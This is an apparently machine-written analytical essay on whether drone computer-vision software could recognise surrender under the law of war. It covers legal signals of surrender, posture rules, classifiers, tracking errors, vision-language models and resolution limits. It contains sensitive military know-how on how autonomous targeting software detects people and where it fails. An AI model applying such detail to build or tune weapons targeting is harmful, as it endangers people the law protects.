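# Can computer vision recognise surrender in combat, and how does it fail?

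## What counts as surrender, and what a machine would have to see

Under the law of war, a fighter surrenders by clearly showing the enemy that he means to stop fighting. The enemy may not attack him after that, as long as he keeps to it. The most common way to surrender is to raise the hands. Suppose a soldier climbs out of a trench with his hands above his head, in front of an armed enemy drone. If a person is watching the drone's video, that person decides whether the soldier is surrendering. If nobody is watching, software has to decide, using the camera image or the drone's other sensors. Can software do this in battle, and what mistakes will it make?

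In *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide for soldiers published by the Geneva security-governance centre DCAF, Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) note that people operate the drones used to take surrenders in Ukraine. If artificial intelligence replaced these operators, they write, one would first have to establish whether it could interpret the signals.

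A drone is an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software can make two kinds of error in recognising surrender. A miss occurs when the software classifies a surrendering person as not surrendering, and a weapon that acts on this error may kill someone the law protects. A false alarm occurs when it classifies someone as surrendering who is not, so the weapon holds its fire against an enemy who can still shoot. Both errors are defined by what the law counts as surrender, which is less clear-cut than the familiar image of a man with his hands up.

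### The rule and its conditions

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". A person is *hors de combat* if the enemy holds him, if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left him defenceless, or if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". In each case, he is protected only if he abstains from any hostile act and does not try to escape. Rule 47 of the study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is almost the same. Customary law is made up of the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC holds that Rule 47 applies both in wars between states and in civil wars.

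The two texts differ in a few words that matter for machines. Article 41, as quoted in Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), protects anyone "recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as being out of the fight. Rule 47 has only "recognized". Under Rule 47, one could argue that a weapon whose software never registered a person's raised hands did not attack anybody "recognized" as out of the fight. Article 41 rules out that argument because it also covers anyone the attacker should have recognised. In practice, Rule 47 probably gives attackers no more latitude. Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018) concludes from a survey of state practice that the general test is whether a reasonable combatant in the same circumstances would have been expected to discern the surrender.

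Buchan writes that it may be unreasonable to expect a soldier who engages the enemy at speed and at night to notice an offer of surrender. But he says a commander who has the enemy pinned down, and cannot see them well because of distance, terrain or weather, may have to use binoculars or night-vision goggles before firing, if they are to hand and the delay does not compromise the mission. Buchan is writing about people, and his test leaves open whether to compare a machine with a soldier in its place or with the best that its own sensors would allow, which could be a far stricter standard.

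The first condition, clear expression, puts the burden on the person who wants to surrender. A US Army legal handbook that Buchan quotes requires him to make his intentions "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal". The attacker generally has no duty to offer him the chance to surrender first, however hopeless his position. Human rights law may impose such a duty where a state controls the situation and could make an arrest instead, though Buchan finds the case law contradictory on this. Retreat does not count as an expression of surrender. Retreating soldiers can regroup and counter-attack, and both the US military and the ICRC accept that an enemy may fire on them. A system that classified all retreating soldiers as surrendering would therefore produce many false alarms.

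The term "hostile act" covers more than shooting. The examples in the ICRC's commentary on Article 41 include destroying equipment and trying to communicate with one's own side, so a man with one hand up and a radio in the other may have lost his protection. Buchan finds that states also treat disobedience as hostile, because someone who refuses to kneel, lie down or stand still when told to has not submitted to his captor. The orders must be reasonable. A captor may not, for instance, order people into danger and then shoot them for refusing. A camera alone cannot show whether someone is disobeying, since that depends on what order he was given and whether he understood it.

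The hostile act that soldiers fear most is a feigned surrender. Perfidy is killing, wounding or capturing an enemy by inviting his trust in a legal protection with the intent to betray it, and the ICRC's online glossary lists feigned surrender as an example. Armies have encountered it often enough to be wary of raised hands.

Surrender is also only one reason to hold fire. An unconscious soldier, who cannot raise his hands, has the same protection as one who does. Buchan argues that civilians who take no part in the fighting have no capacity to surrender, because nobody may attack them anyway. Software that spared people only when it detected a surrender signal would be unlawful even if its detector made no errors.

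### The accepted signals

No treaty lists every act that counts as surrender. According to the ICRC's commentary, which both Buchan and Jasutis et al. quote, a soldier on land usually surrenders by laying down his arms and raising his hands. He may also cease fire, wave a white flag and come out of a shelter with his hands up. If the enemy surprises him, he may raise his arms "even though he may still be carrying weapons". Software therefore cannot treat a visible weapon as proof that a person is still fighting, because a man with a rifle slung across his chest and both hands in the air may have legally surrendered.

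Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, suggests that a machine could find enemy soldiers by looking for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He thinks it much harder to tell that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up, because the machine then has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. Under the heat-and-radar rule, a soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet remains a target because the firearm is still within half a metre of him.

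The European Court of Human Rights came close to setting a minimum signal in *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), a case about a shooting during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Tamás Kaszás, who led a group of insurgents, had a handgun hidden in his coat. Another insurgent told the officers facing them that the group was unarmed, but a disarmed policeman revealed that Kaszás had a gun. After a heated quarrel, Kaszás drew the weapon, and an order to fire followed at once. The Court had to decide whether he had "laid down his arms". According to the judgment, which Jasutis and colleagues reproduce at length, a person in such circumstances has to signal surrender clearly by laying down his arms and raising his hands or, at the very least, by raising his hands. The Court could not establish what Kaszás meant to do with the gun, but it did not need to because he had done neither.

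This is about as helpful as the law gets for a machine, because it names one posture that a camera can look for. But a system can't safely treat raised hands as the only sign of surrender. The Court was addressing circumstances like those in the case, a face-to-face confrontation between armed groups. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service on international crimes, reproduces a passage in which the lawyer Michael Cottier argues that the law requires no particular signal when it is obvious to the attackers that their targets are hors de combat. Video also would not have shown the pistol in Kaszás's coat until he drew it.

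The white flag is an unreliable sign of surrender because states disagree about what it means. In Buchan's survey of military manuals, those of Belgium, Cameroon and France list it as a sign of surrender, while those of the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it as a request to talk, which may or may not lead to a surrender. The British manual also treats it as a request to talk, but adds that in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during an action. Buchan concludes that states do not agree enough for the white flag to be a legally recognised signal of surrender, although the ICRC's glossary lists it as one.

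The stricter reading has very old origins. The flag protected envoys who came to negotiate, and the side that raised it had to send someone forward. A US Army handbook illustrates the danger of assuming that the flag means more than a wish to negotiate with an incident at Goose Green in the Falklands War of 1982. Some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and enemy fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another, which may never have seen the flag, was not.

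A weapon's software might not need to resolve the legal dispute. Jasutis and colleagues advise soldiers that the party showing the flag must stop firing and that, once it has, their own side should stop too. On that advice, a machine that detected a white flag and no further shooting should hold its fire under either reading. However, it could not determine from the flag alone how many of the people nearby the flag applies to.

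The signals described so far apply to soldiers on foot. A camera can't see the hands of a crew inside a closed tank. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that the commander might turn the main gun away from the capturing soldiers and order the crew out. A machine would then have to judge where the gun was pointing relative to the troops, and whether the crew were surrendering or just abandoning a damaged vehicle. Ships traditionally surrender by lowering their flag. For aircraft, the ICRC's commentary mentions waggling the wings while opening the cockpit, but Jasutis and colleagues find no universally accepted standard. They advise pilots to use every available signal, such as announcing the surrender by radio, jettisoning weapons and lowering the landing gear. The radio call is the clearest of these, but a camera can't detect it. Nobody may attack aircrew who bail out of an aircraft in distress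 while they are descending, and once on enemy ground they must get a reasonable opportunity to surrender unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. Paratroopers don't have this protection, though they may look much the same from a distance.

### Surrender as a sequence

Jasutis and colleagues divide a surrender into three stages: attempted, processing and completed. In the attempted stage, the soldier signals that he is surrendering. The other side should stop shooting at him, but it may keep its guns pointed at him and go on fighting his comrades. In a worked example, several soldiers fifty metres away shout that they surrender, leave their trench, lay down their weapons and raise their hands, while others on their side keep firing. Only those who have signalled are protected, and their protection begins at once. If crossfire kills one of them while both sides fight on, that alone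 does not make his death unlawful. Software would therefore have to classify each person separately, because a single classification for the group would be wrong for at least one person.

Processing covers the approach and capture. The surrendering soldiers walk slowly with their hands up or behind their heads, or crawl, or lie down, and follow instructions while the captors restrain and search them. The guide describes a case in which forty soldiers have laid down their weapons two hundred metres away and are walking towards the captors' trench. At fifty metres, twenty of them start running straight at it. According to the guide, they could conceivably be fleeing fire, perhaps from their own side, but they may also be attacking, and it matters whether anyone had told them to walk. If the context suggests a trick, the captors may fire on the runners, but they still have to judge whether the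 other twenty mean to surrender, and those who clearly do remain protected.

A still image from that moment would show forty men without rifles, half of them in mid-stride. It would not show that they had put their weapons down a hundred and fifty metres back, what instructions they had heard, or who was shooting at them. With video, a system that tracked each man from the trench onwards could detect that he had discarded a rifle and had not picked up another. It would still not have the instructions unless it had issued them itself or had a record of them.

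Buchan describes the first clear signal of surrender as creating a presumption that the person is out of the fight, which later conduct can rebut. The presumption can also return. According to the ICRC's commentary, a hostile act permits countermeasures only until the attacker recognises, or should recognise, that the person is hors de combat once again. A person's status can therefore change twice within a minute, and a machine that classified them only once, before aiming, would miss any later change.

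In the completed stage, the captors are satisfied that the surrender is genuine and unconditional and that the prisoners pose no threat. Jasutis and colleagues write that nobody may attack the prisoners from this point onwards, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier, firmer statement that protection begins when a soldier clearly expresses his intention to surrender. The earlier statement fits the treaty better. Article 41 lists capture and the expression of an intention to surrender as separate grounds for protection, and the second would be pointless if it applied only after capture. Cottier, in another passage on the Case Matrix Network's site, explains that the ban on attack is meant to cover the time between laying down arms and becoming a prisoner of war.

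A drone operates only in that interval. It cannot search anyone or tie anyone's hands, so it cannot bring a surrender to the third stage without troops nearby.

### Whether the attacker must be able to take prisoners

Some lawyers would say that people cannot surrender to a drone on its own. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015, updated in 2016) holds that an offer of surrender puts a person hors de combat only if the other side can feasibly accept it. According to Jasutis and colleagues, the manual takes "feasible" to mean that the opposing force can take custody practically and safely. The manual's example is an anti-aircraft gun crew who fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks. The second aircraft cannot land and take them prisoner, so in the department's view their offer has no effect. Another example is a soldier who throws down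 his weapon fifty metres from an enemy position while his unit is assaulting it, and expects the defenders to accept his surrender while they fight off everyone else. A US military lawyer once went further and advised a helicopter crew in Iraq that people cannot surrender to an aircraft at all, but Buchan rejects that advice.

Jasutis and colleagues reject the feasibility condition. They argue that Article 41 does not contain it and that the word "offer" is misleading because it suggests that soldiers are free to decline. The ICRC's glossary calls surrender a unilateral act. Buchan describes surrender as an exchange of offer and acceptance, but he holds that the other side must accept a valid offer. He asks only whether the attacker could reasonably have discerned the offer. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 41 does not bind it as treaty law. The argument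 must therefore rest on customary law, where the practice of a large military power carries some weight.

The gun-crew example is persuasive partly because it combines two difficulties. The first is that the pilot has only seconds, and may be unable to see the raised hands or break off the attack in time. The words "in the circumstances, should be recognized" already cover this, without any condition about custody. The second is that the pilot cannot land to take the crew into custody. If the aircraft had been circling for ten minutes while the crew stood beside their gun with their hands up, the inability to land would seem a poor reason to kill them.

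The rules on prisoners support the same conclusion. Buchan notes that the rule of surrender obliges an army to refrain from attack but not to detain anybody. Article 41 requires the release of prisoners whom a unit cannot evacuate because of unusual conditions of combat. Jasutis and colleagues apply the principle to a platoon that has sent sixty prisoners to a building five hundred metres away with four guards. A battle starts and the commander recalls the guards. The guards must go and may not harm the prisoners first, even if the prisoners are likely to rejoin the enemy. In support, the guide cites a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which describes the obligation as one "to desist from further attack". If an army's inability to guard prisoners does not permit it to kill them, it is hard to see why the same inability should permit it to kill a man who has clearly surrendered and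 is waiting for someone to come. A defender of the US position could reply that these prisoners are already in custody and that their case proves nothing about a soldier whom nobody has captured.

Whether an autonomous drone needs to recognise surrender depends on which of the two views one takes. On the US view, a drone operating far behind enemy lines, with no friendly troops who could collect a prisoner, might lawfully attack people with their hands up, so a surrender detector would add nothing. On the view of Jasutis and colleagues, which has better support in the text, the drone must hold its fire as soon as the signal is clear. This is a military disadvantage, because a soldier may surrender, wait until the drone's battery runs low, then walk back to the trench and pick up his rifle. That would end his protection, as an attempt to escape or a return to the fight, but only a drone still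 watching him could act on it.

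## How software decides that a person's hands are raised

Software that detects posture from video usually works in five steps. It finds the people in each frame, tracks each person across frames, locates their joints, checks whether the joint positions match a posture, and reports a result only when it holds over several frames. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early error tends to carry through to the result.

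### From a picture to a skeleton

The first step is person detection. Engineers train a neural network on images in which people have drawn boxes around human figures. The network then draws boxes on new images and gives each a score between 0 and 1, and the software keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. It also keeps boxes around tree stumps and piles of clothing if the threshold is low, and drops people who look small or are half hidden if the threshold is high.

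The camera software never checks the hands of a person the detector has dropped, but a weapon that finds its targets another way could still aim at him. The weapon Sparrow imagined, for example, looks for body heat next to the radar reflection of a firearm. A weapon that aims only at people inside this detector's boxes will not aim at him.

Tracking gives each person a number, which is meant to stay with him from frame to frame. The tracker predicts each person's position in the next frame from his recent movement, often compares his appearance as well, and assigns his number to the new box that fits best. Without this step, the software could not determine whether raised hands in consecutive frames belong to the same man.

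Pose estimation then reduces each person to a skeleton of joints. OpenPose, a widely used program, returns 18 joints. *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025) sets out the common method, in which a network produces a heatmap for each joint that scores how likely the joint is to be at each point in the image. The software takes the point with the highest score as the joint's position. Every heatmap has a highest score, even when the wrist is behind a wall, so the software always gets a position for the wrist. It has to use that score as a rough measure of how far to trust the position.

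Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to detecting people and estimating their poses. In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) did both on a computer aboard a small drone in about 20 milliseconds a frame. Accuracy is harder to achieve. *ATRACT* (2026), a project on finding and sorting casualties, points out that people filmed from above look small and are partly hidden by their own bodies, which weakens the cues that pose estimators need.

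### A rule for raised hands

The simplest check on a skeleton is a fixed rule, such as: report surrender if both wrists are above both shoulders for N consecutive frames. Image software measures height downwards from the top edge of the picture, so a smaller *y* means a higher point. The hands count as raised in a frame if

$$\max(y_{\text{left wrist}},\ y_{\text{right wrist}}) < \min(y_{\text{left shoulder}},\ y_{\text{right shoulder}})$$

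and if all four joints have heatmap peaks above some minimum. The software reports surrender once this has held in each of the last N frames. At 30 frames a second, N = 15 means half a second.

*Pose2Drone* (Marinov, Vasileva and colleagues, 2021) describes a working system of this kind, in which a person steers a small drone by moving his arms. Its "Up" command resembles the hands-up posture. Both hands must be above the shoulders and both elbows bent at between 60 and 120 degrees, for three frames in a row. In a test on one person standing one to three metres from the camera, the software recognised 98.8% of individual "Up" frames. Anyone using this command to detect surrender would first have to widen the range of elbow angles, because it excludes a man who stretches his arms straight up. The software recognised only 66.6% of "Down" frames, which the researchers say is because the pose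 is hard to perform. An injured man could have the same trouble with "Up".

A smaller N shortens the wait before the software reports raised hands, but it also makes the software report people who raise their hands only for a moment. Suppose, for illustration, that the software places all four joints correctly in 95% of frames and that errors occur at random. With N = 15, it would need about 23 frames on average, or three-quarters of a second, to report a man who keeps his hands up throughout. If it placed the joints correctly in only 80% of frames, it would need about 137 frames, or more than four and a half seconds. Real errors don't occur at random. A branch in front of a wrist may stay there for as long as the man stands still, in which case the software never reports him.

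The table runs the rule on seven cases.

| What the person is doing | What the rule reports | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a grenade | Surrender, if both wrists pass above the shoulders during the throw and N is only a few frames | False alarm |
| Climbing a ladder or a trench wall | Surrender, because both hands hold on above the shoulders for seconds at a time | False alarm |
| Carrying a load overhead | Surrender, for as long as he carries it | False alarm |
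| Surrendering with one wounded arm | No surrender, because one wrist stays low | Miss |
| Surrendering with hands behind the head | No surrender, if the head hides the wrists and their peaks fall below the minimum | Miss |
| Surrendering face down, arms stretched out past the head | Surrender if his head points to the top of the picture, no surrender if it points to the bottom | Miss in the second position |
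| Surrendering with hands up and a rifle slung across the chest | Surrender | None |

A larger N stops the rule from firing on a grenade throw, which is over quickly, but not on a soldier climbing a ladder or carrying a load. An engineer could accept a single raised wrist so that the rule recognises a wounded man who can lift only one arm, but it would then also fire on a soldier who is waving his comrades forward, or holding up one hand while he uses a radio with the other.

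For the man lying face down, "above" in the picture is not "above" in the world. If the drone flies round to his other side, the rule gives the opposite answer although he has not moved. Engineers could instead measure along the line from his hips to his head and check whether his wrists lie beyond his shoulders. This would recognise the surrendering man from any side, but it would also pick out a soldier lying on his stomach and aiming a rifle, because his wrists are beyond his shoulders too. The two men's skeletons are similar, so the software would need to detect the rifle to tell them apart.

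Adding a weapon detector and treating anyone with a weapon as still fighting would make the rule fail in the one case in the table that it gets right, the man with the slung rifle. He may lawfully surrender without putting the rifle down, and the rule classifies him correctly only because a skeleton doesn't include the rifle. The software would have to work out what he is doing with the rifle, which is harder than detecting it.

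### Training a classifier instead

Engineers can also train a classifier on examples instead of writing a rule. Some classifiers use the skeleton, and others use a short video clip. A clip shows movement, so a classifier that uses one has a better chance of telling a throw from hands that go up and stay up. But its accuracy depends on the training examples, and unless engineers add a category for everything else, it has to assign every movement to one of the categories it was trained on.

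*MoRSE* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that recognises rescuers' arm signals from the motion of a smartwatch rather than from a camera. The researchers trained it on five signals and a sixth category of random movements, such as walking, typing and scratching one's head. It scored 95.27% on people it had not been trained on. It put about 5% of the real signals in the random category. The researchers think this was probably because they had included many random movements that resembled signals, to protect against false alarms. A surrender detector trained on many examples of people climbing or carrying loads would likewise raise fewer false alarms but miss more surrenders.

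*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh, 2026) compared a fixed rule with a trained classifier on a small indoor drone that takes commands from hand poses. In flight, the classifier was right in 85.0% of frames and the rule in 65.1%. However, 82% of the gap came from the commands "forward" and "back", which the rule tried to read from changes in the apparent size of the hand. On "left", the rule did slightly better than the classifier. The two also used different sets of poses. The study therefore does not show which method is better at recognising raised hands, the kind of large, fairly static posture on which a fixed rule should do comparatively well.

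The same study tested a way of smoothing decisions over several frames. The drone obeyed gestures only while it recognised its operator's face. The software granted authority when the match score reached 0.55 and withdrew it only after three consecutive frames below 0.45, so that brief dips didn't interrupt control. This cut the drone's switches between modes from 78.5 to 15.7 a minute, but it also accepted strangers as the operator in 5.6% of their frames, whereas a plain threshold had accepted none. A surrender detector smoothed in this way would change its answer less often, but it would also be slower to detect that a man has picked his rifle up again.

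### When the tracker swaps two men

The law protects the individual who has signalled surrender, so the software has to attach each signal to the right person. Suppose soldier A has raised his hands, and the software has stored "surrendered" under his tracking number, 1. Soldier B, number 2, is still fighting. A walks right and B walks left, and both pass behind a truck. The tracker predicts from their movement that A will come out on the right and B on the left, but both men turn round behind the truck. A comes out on the left and gets number 2, while B comes out on the right and gets number 1. The software now has B marked as surrendered instead of A.

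The software now gives A's protection to B (a false alarm) and treats A as a target (a miss). A can correct the mistake only by satisfying the rule again from the beginning, which may not happen if he has since put his hands behind his head, as prisoners often do. Comparing the men's appearance helps when they look different, but two soldiers in the same muddy uniform, each a few dozen pixels tall, may look the same.

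The software could store nothing and classify each person only by what he is doing now. Swapping two men's identities would then no longer transfer one man's status to the other. But the software would also have no record that someone had thrown away his rifle a hundred and fifty metres back, which was the most useful information it could have in the case of the forty advancing soldiers. A more cautious design would hold fire on everyone who went behind the truck until it had identified each of them again. This would protect A, but it would also spare B for a while.

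Research systems already make errors of this kind. When the software of Marinov and colleagues fails to match its user's face, it follows the head nearest to where it last matched the user. The drone of Salih and colleagues checks that the picture contains the authorised face and a hand, but not that the hand belongs to that person, so a bystander could give the command. The researchers also found that their software was examining the part of the image where a face had been after the face had moved away. When they made it discard any face box older than 0.35 seconds, the share of frames in which it appeared to be comparing only background fell from 56% to 20%.

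*UAV-OVVIS* (2026), a study of tracking in drone video, uses a standard measure called HOTA, which combines how accurately the software detects objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. A tracker that often confuses people can still score well if it detects them accurately. Evaluations of surrender recognition therefore need to report the identity score separately, and to test it on groups of people in identical clothing.

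### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a question in words, and answers in words. An operator could ask it what the man on the left is doing, whether he is holding anything, and whether he seems to be giving up. It needs no list of postures written in advance. In principle, it could avoid the posture rule's errors by identifying the ladder, crate or grenade that a skeleton leaves out, and by recognising that the man's comrades are still shooting.

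Rolly's *A Data Capture and Gesture Recognition System to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a similar system that a student team at the University of Virginia built for the US Army. It was meant to let soldiers on search and rescue operations command a robot where speech is impractical. The team chose seven upper-body military gestures for their simplicity and usefulness. A camera recorded colour and depth, the software picked out key frames, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model, identified the gesture. The model's prompt included descriptions of the gestures retrieved from military documents and told it to reason in steps. The software then sent the matching command to the robot.

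The system identified about 80% of the gestures correctly, where guessing among seven would give about 14%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a system's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was 89.9%. These are good results for a model without special training on these gestures, but the test conditions were favourable. The performers were trying to be understood, and they used signals from a short list given to the model. Rolly argues in an accompanying thesis that armies should not yet field fully autonomous weapons, partly because such weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians in poor conditions.

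Results were much worse for less tidy gestures. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen et al., 2025) tested several models on the gestures people use to direct traffic. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, against an expert baseline of 0.70, and Bossen et al. considered none of them trustworthy enough to use. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do, but how much better they would be at recognising surrender is unknown.

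Delay may be harder to remove. Salih and colleagues connected a small language model to their drone to comment on its decisions. The model received a written summary rather than images and took an average of 1.77 seconds to reply, while the drone issued a command every tenth of a second. About one call in twenty timed out. An attack drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 35 metres in 1.77 seconds. A larger model on a ground station might give better answers, but it would need a radio link that an enemy could jam. Engineers could run a fast posture rule on every frame and send only doubtful cases to the slower model, but this would help only if the weapon held its fire while waiting for the reply.

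Language models also make things up, and their false statements can read as fluently as their true ones. The one on this drone repeatedly reported that the battery was low, once when the charge was 94%. It was a very small model, and a larger one would probably report the charge correctly. But a language model's errors are harder to check than those of a posture rule, which leaves four joint positions for an engineer to examine. If a model wrongly reports that a man is reaching for a pistol, the operator has little evidence to check it against. Salih and colleagues gave their model no access to the controls.

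### High scores on familiar people

Many published scores for gesture recognition are above 95%. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) reports 96.14% for hand gestures that command a drone, almost 90% at five metres, and fewer than 2% false positives. The drone hovers when the system misses a gesture, but a weapon that misses a surrender may continue its attack, so the same error rate would have much worse consequences. The recent study *Seeing Without Light* used colour and thermal cameras to record 107 people making seven gestures, and reached 98.9% at distances of four to eight feet.

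The highest reported accuracy for recognising body gestures filmed from a drone, above 99%, is older and probably too high. It comes from a system that Liu and Szirányi described in 2021, which lets people in distress call a rescue drone. The system recognised ten gestures and postures. According to *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), these included "Attention" to start communicating with the drone, "Cancel" to stop, and ordinary actions such as squatting and walking. Varga (2026) re-examined how the researchers reached the accuracy figure in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*.

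The researchers had filmed six people and randomly assigned 90% of the data to training and 10% to testing. One person is about 17% of the six, so a random tenth of the data can't consist of people absent from the training set. Varga concludes that they most likely pooled all the frames before dividing them. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so many test images would have had a near-copy in the training set. A classifier can then score well by matching a particular person's build and habits, without learning what the gesture looks like on anyone else.

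Varga's argument from the six people is hard to rebut, but his other evidence is weaker. He notes that accuracy was slightly higher on the test data than on the training data, which is unusual, and that three chatbots also identified a possible leak when he showed them the curves. But he had raised the possibility himself by asking them whether there were signs of one. He did not retrain the system on a proper split, so nobody knows how far below 99% its accuracy would fall.

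Salih and colleagues tested hand-pose recognition for their own drone, using seven poses. Accuracy was 99.7% when they trained and tested on frames from the same recording session, but averaged 91.0% when they trained on three sessions and tested on a fourth. It fell to 78.3% on video sent through the drone's own camera and radio link while the drone was on the ground, and was 85.0% in flight. Same-session accuracy rose from 94.9% with 100 frames of each pose to 99.7% with 400, as one would expect if near-identical frames in the training and test sets were inflating the score. All the tests used one operator, whose hand was less than a metre from the drone in the flight test, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper limit on the system's accuracy with people it was not trained on.

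The researchers' test on the ground did not even show which mistakes the drone would make in the air. On the ground, the classifier had tended to read "right" as "back", and the researchers predicted in writing that it would do the same in flight. Instead, it read "right" correctly almost every time and confused "back" with "left" and "right".

### What drones manage with strangers

Fairer tests use people who weren't in the training data. A common one is UAV-Human, a collection of drone videos in which 119 people perform 155 actions. *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* presents a network that did better than every earlier method in its comparison, scoring 53.6% on one standard division of the people and 80.2% on the other. The large difference suggests that the score depends heavily on which people are in the test set. The same network scored 96.8% on new people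 in a collection of 120 actions filmed by fixed cameras. The number of actions therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two collections, and something about the drone footage must.

Kim, Wu and Hodgins (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Strategies for Efficient Cross-Domain Action Recognition*, used an easier set of 11 actions plus standing idle. Their best model, trained on real aerial video, recognised the action in 72.9% of two-second clips of people who weren't in its training videos. The same type of model recognised 60 to 62% when trained only on video shot from the ground. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-OVO*, report scores of up to 68.5% on 155 actions at camera angles like those in training, and much lower scores at steeper angles. They divided their videos by angle rather than by person, so part of that 68.5% may again come from testing on people who also appeared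 in training.

None of these figures measures how accurately a system detects surrender. A system choosing among 155 actions can lose accuracy by confusing two ways of handling a small object, which would not matter here. Raising both hands is a big movement, and a detector that had to find only that would very likely score higher. But an average over many actions can hide a very poor result on one of them. In the flight test of hand poses, the classifier was 85.0% accurate overall but recognised one command only a third of the time. A buyer would need the miss rate and false-alarm rate for surrender, measured on people new to the system.

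### No public test of surrender

There appears to be no public dataset of people surrendering in combat and no published test of software meant to recognise it, though armies and manufacturers may have their own. *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026), by the founder of an advocacy group called the Human Flag Association, argues that where surrender recognition is technically achievable, systematically leaving it out of military AI may warrant legal scrutiny. Nardacci lists the availability of labelled training data as one way to judge whether it is achievable, but this is not evidence that such data exists.

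The public gesture datasets mostly contain commands. *Robot Control Gestures (RoCoG)* has real and computer-generated videos of gestures such as "follow me". *FR-GESTURE* (2026) covers the signals first responders use to direct a robot. UAV-Gesture, described in the survey *UAV (Unmanned Aerial Vehicles)* (2024), has 119 outdoor clips of gestures for steering a drone. Its makers' own classifier reached 91.9% accuracy on them. General collections are much bigger, and one listed in *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) has 9,300 hours of video from drones and ground cameras, labelled with 37 kinds of activity. Some collections may well include volunteers who raise both hands when asked. Such clips could help train a posture detector, but they are of little use for measuring how often it would mistake a soldier climbing out of a trench for one who is surrendering.

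A useful test would need video of whole surrenders, from the first signal to capture, with each person labelled separately at each moment. It would also need many clips of soldiers climbing, carrying and throwing, and some of men crossing paths behind cover. Filming real surrenders for this purpose is hardly possible, so most of the material would have to come from actors or computer graphics.

Kim and colleagues' results offer some hope for that approach. Their model, trained on real ground video and computer-generated aerial video, reached 72.5% on real aerial clips, almost the same as when it was trained with real aerial video. The animations came from recordings of people performing the actions. For surrender, somebody would first have to decide what the actors should do, and the detector's training examples could only be as varied as those instructions.

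## Distance, darkness, smoke and cover

The posture rule depends on locating only four points on the body, the two wrists and two shoulders. Most of the software described so far worked from close, well-lit views of them. But a soldier surrendering in battle may be hundreds of metres from the camera, in the dark, behind smoke or at the bottom of a trench.

### How many pixels an arm gets

A person's height in a picture depends on how many pixels the camera has, how wide a view they cover and how far away the person is:

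$$h = \frac{W H}{2 d \tan(\theta/2)}$$

Here *h* is the person's height in pixels, *W* the width of the picture in pixels, *H* the person's height in metres, *d* the distance in metres and *θ* the camera's horizontal angle of view. The example uses a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the width of the Full HD video that Farooq and colleagues used on their drone, and assumes a 60-degree angle of view.

At 100 metres, this camera has about 17 pixels per metre of the scene. A person 1.8 metres tall is 30 pixels high, a raised arm is about 9 pixels long from shoulder to wrist, and a forearm is less than 2 pixels thick. At 500 metres, the same person is 6 pixels high and the raised arm is 2 pixels long.

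Enlarging the person in software adds no detail. The pose estimator on Farooq and colleagues' drone stretches the image of each person to fit a box 256 pixels high, so it would magnify the man at 100 metres more than eight times but still work from the same few pixels. A zoom lens does add detail, but it narrows the view. With a 10-degree view, the man at 500 metres would be about 40 pixels high, but the picture would cover a strip only 87 metres wide and might leave out comrades who are still shooting.

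Small figures are hard even to detect. Researchers score detectors and pose estimators by average precision (AP), which measures how well the software's boxes or joints match those that people have marked, averaged over ten levels of strictness. AP runs from 0 to 100, but it is not the percentage of people or joints the software gets right. In a preliminary test on drone pictures, Farooq and colleagues' detector scored 53.6 on large figures, 40.0 on medium ones and 18.4 on small ones. "Small" usually means covering less than 32 by 32 pixels, which includes the man at 100 metres.

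The researchers accepted this because people too small to detect would probably not yield a usable pose anyway. When their detector did find someone at low resolution, the joint scores often fell below their minimum of 0.4. They suggest that detecting distant people may be enough for most applications. It is not enough for a weapon, because software can detect a person from much farther away than it can locate his wrists. Between those two distances, it can aim at him but cannot recognise whether he is surrendering.

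Pose estimation from drone video has improved, but less for models that can run on a drone. *UAV-Human* (2021), which introduced the drone video dataset of that name, reported an average precision (AP) of about 57 for two pose estimators and suggested that changing distances and angles, varied postures and complex occlusion lowered the scores. Farooq and colleagues reached 73.2 on the same dataset with a large network that they could not run on their drone's computer, and 65.8 with the small network that they ran on board.

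### From metres to seconds

The distances and times below are based on the assumption that software can read a posture once the person is 30 pixels high. This is not a measured limit, and if the true figure were 60 pixels, the distances and times would all halve. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. With the camera described above, it could first read the man's posture at 100 metres, 3.6 seconds before hitting him.

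If the drone has a cheaper camera, 720 pixels wide with a 120-degree view, the man reaches 30 pixels only when he is about 12 metres away, 0.45 seconds before impact. A fisheye lens, which spreads the pixels more evenly across the view, would extend this to about 21 metres and 0.74 seconds.

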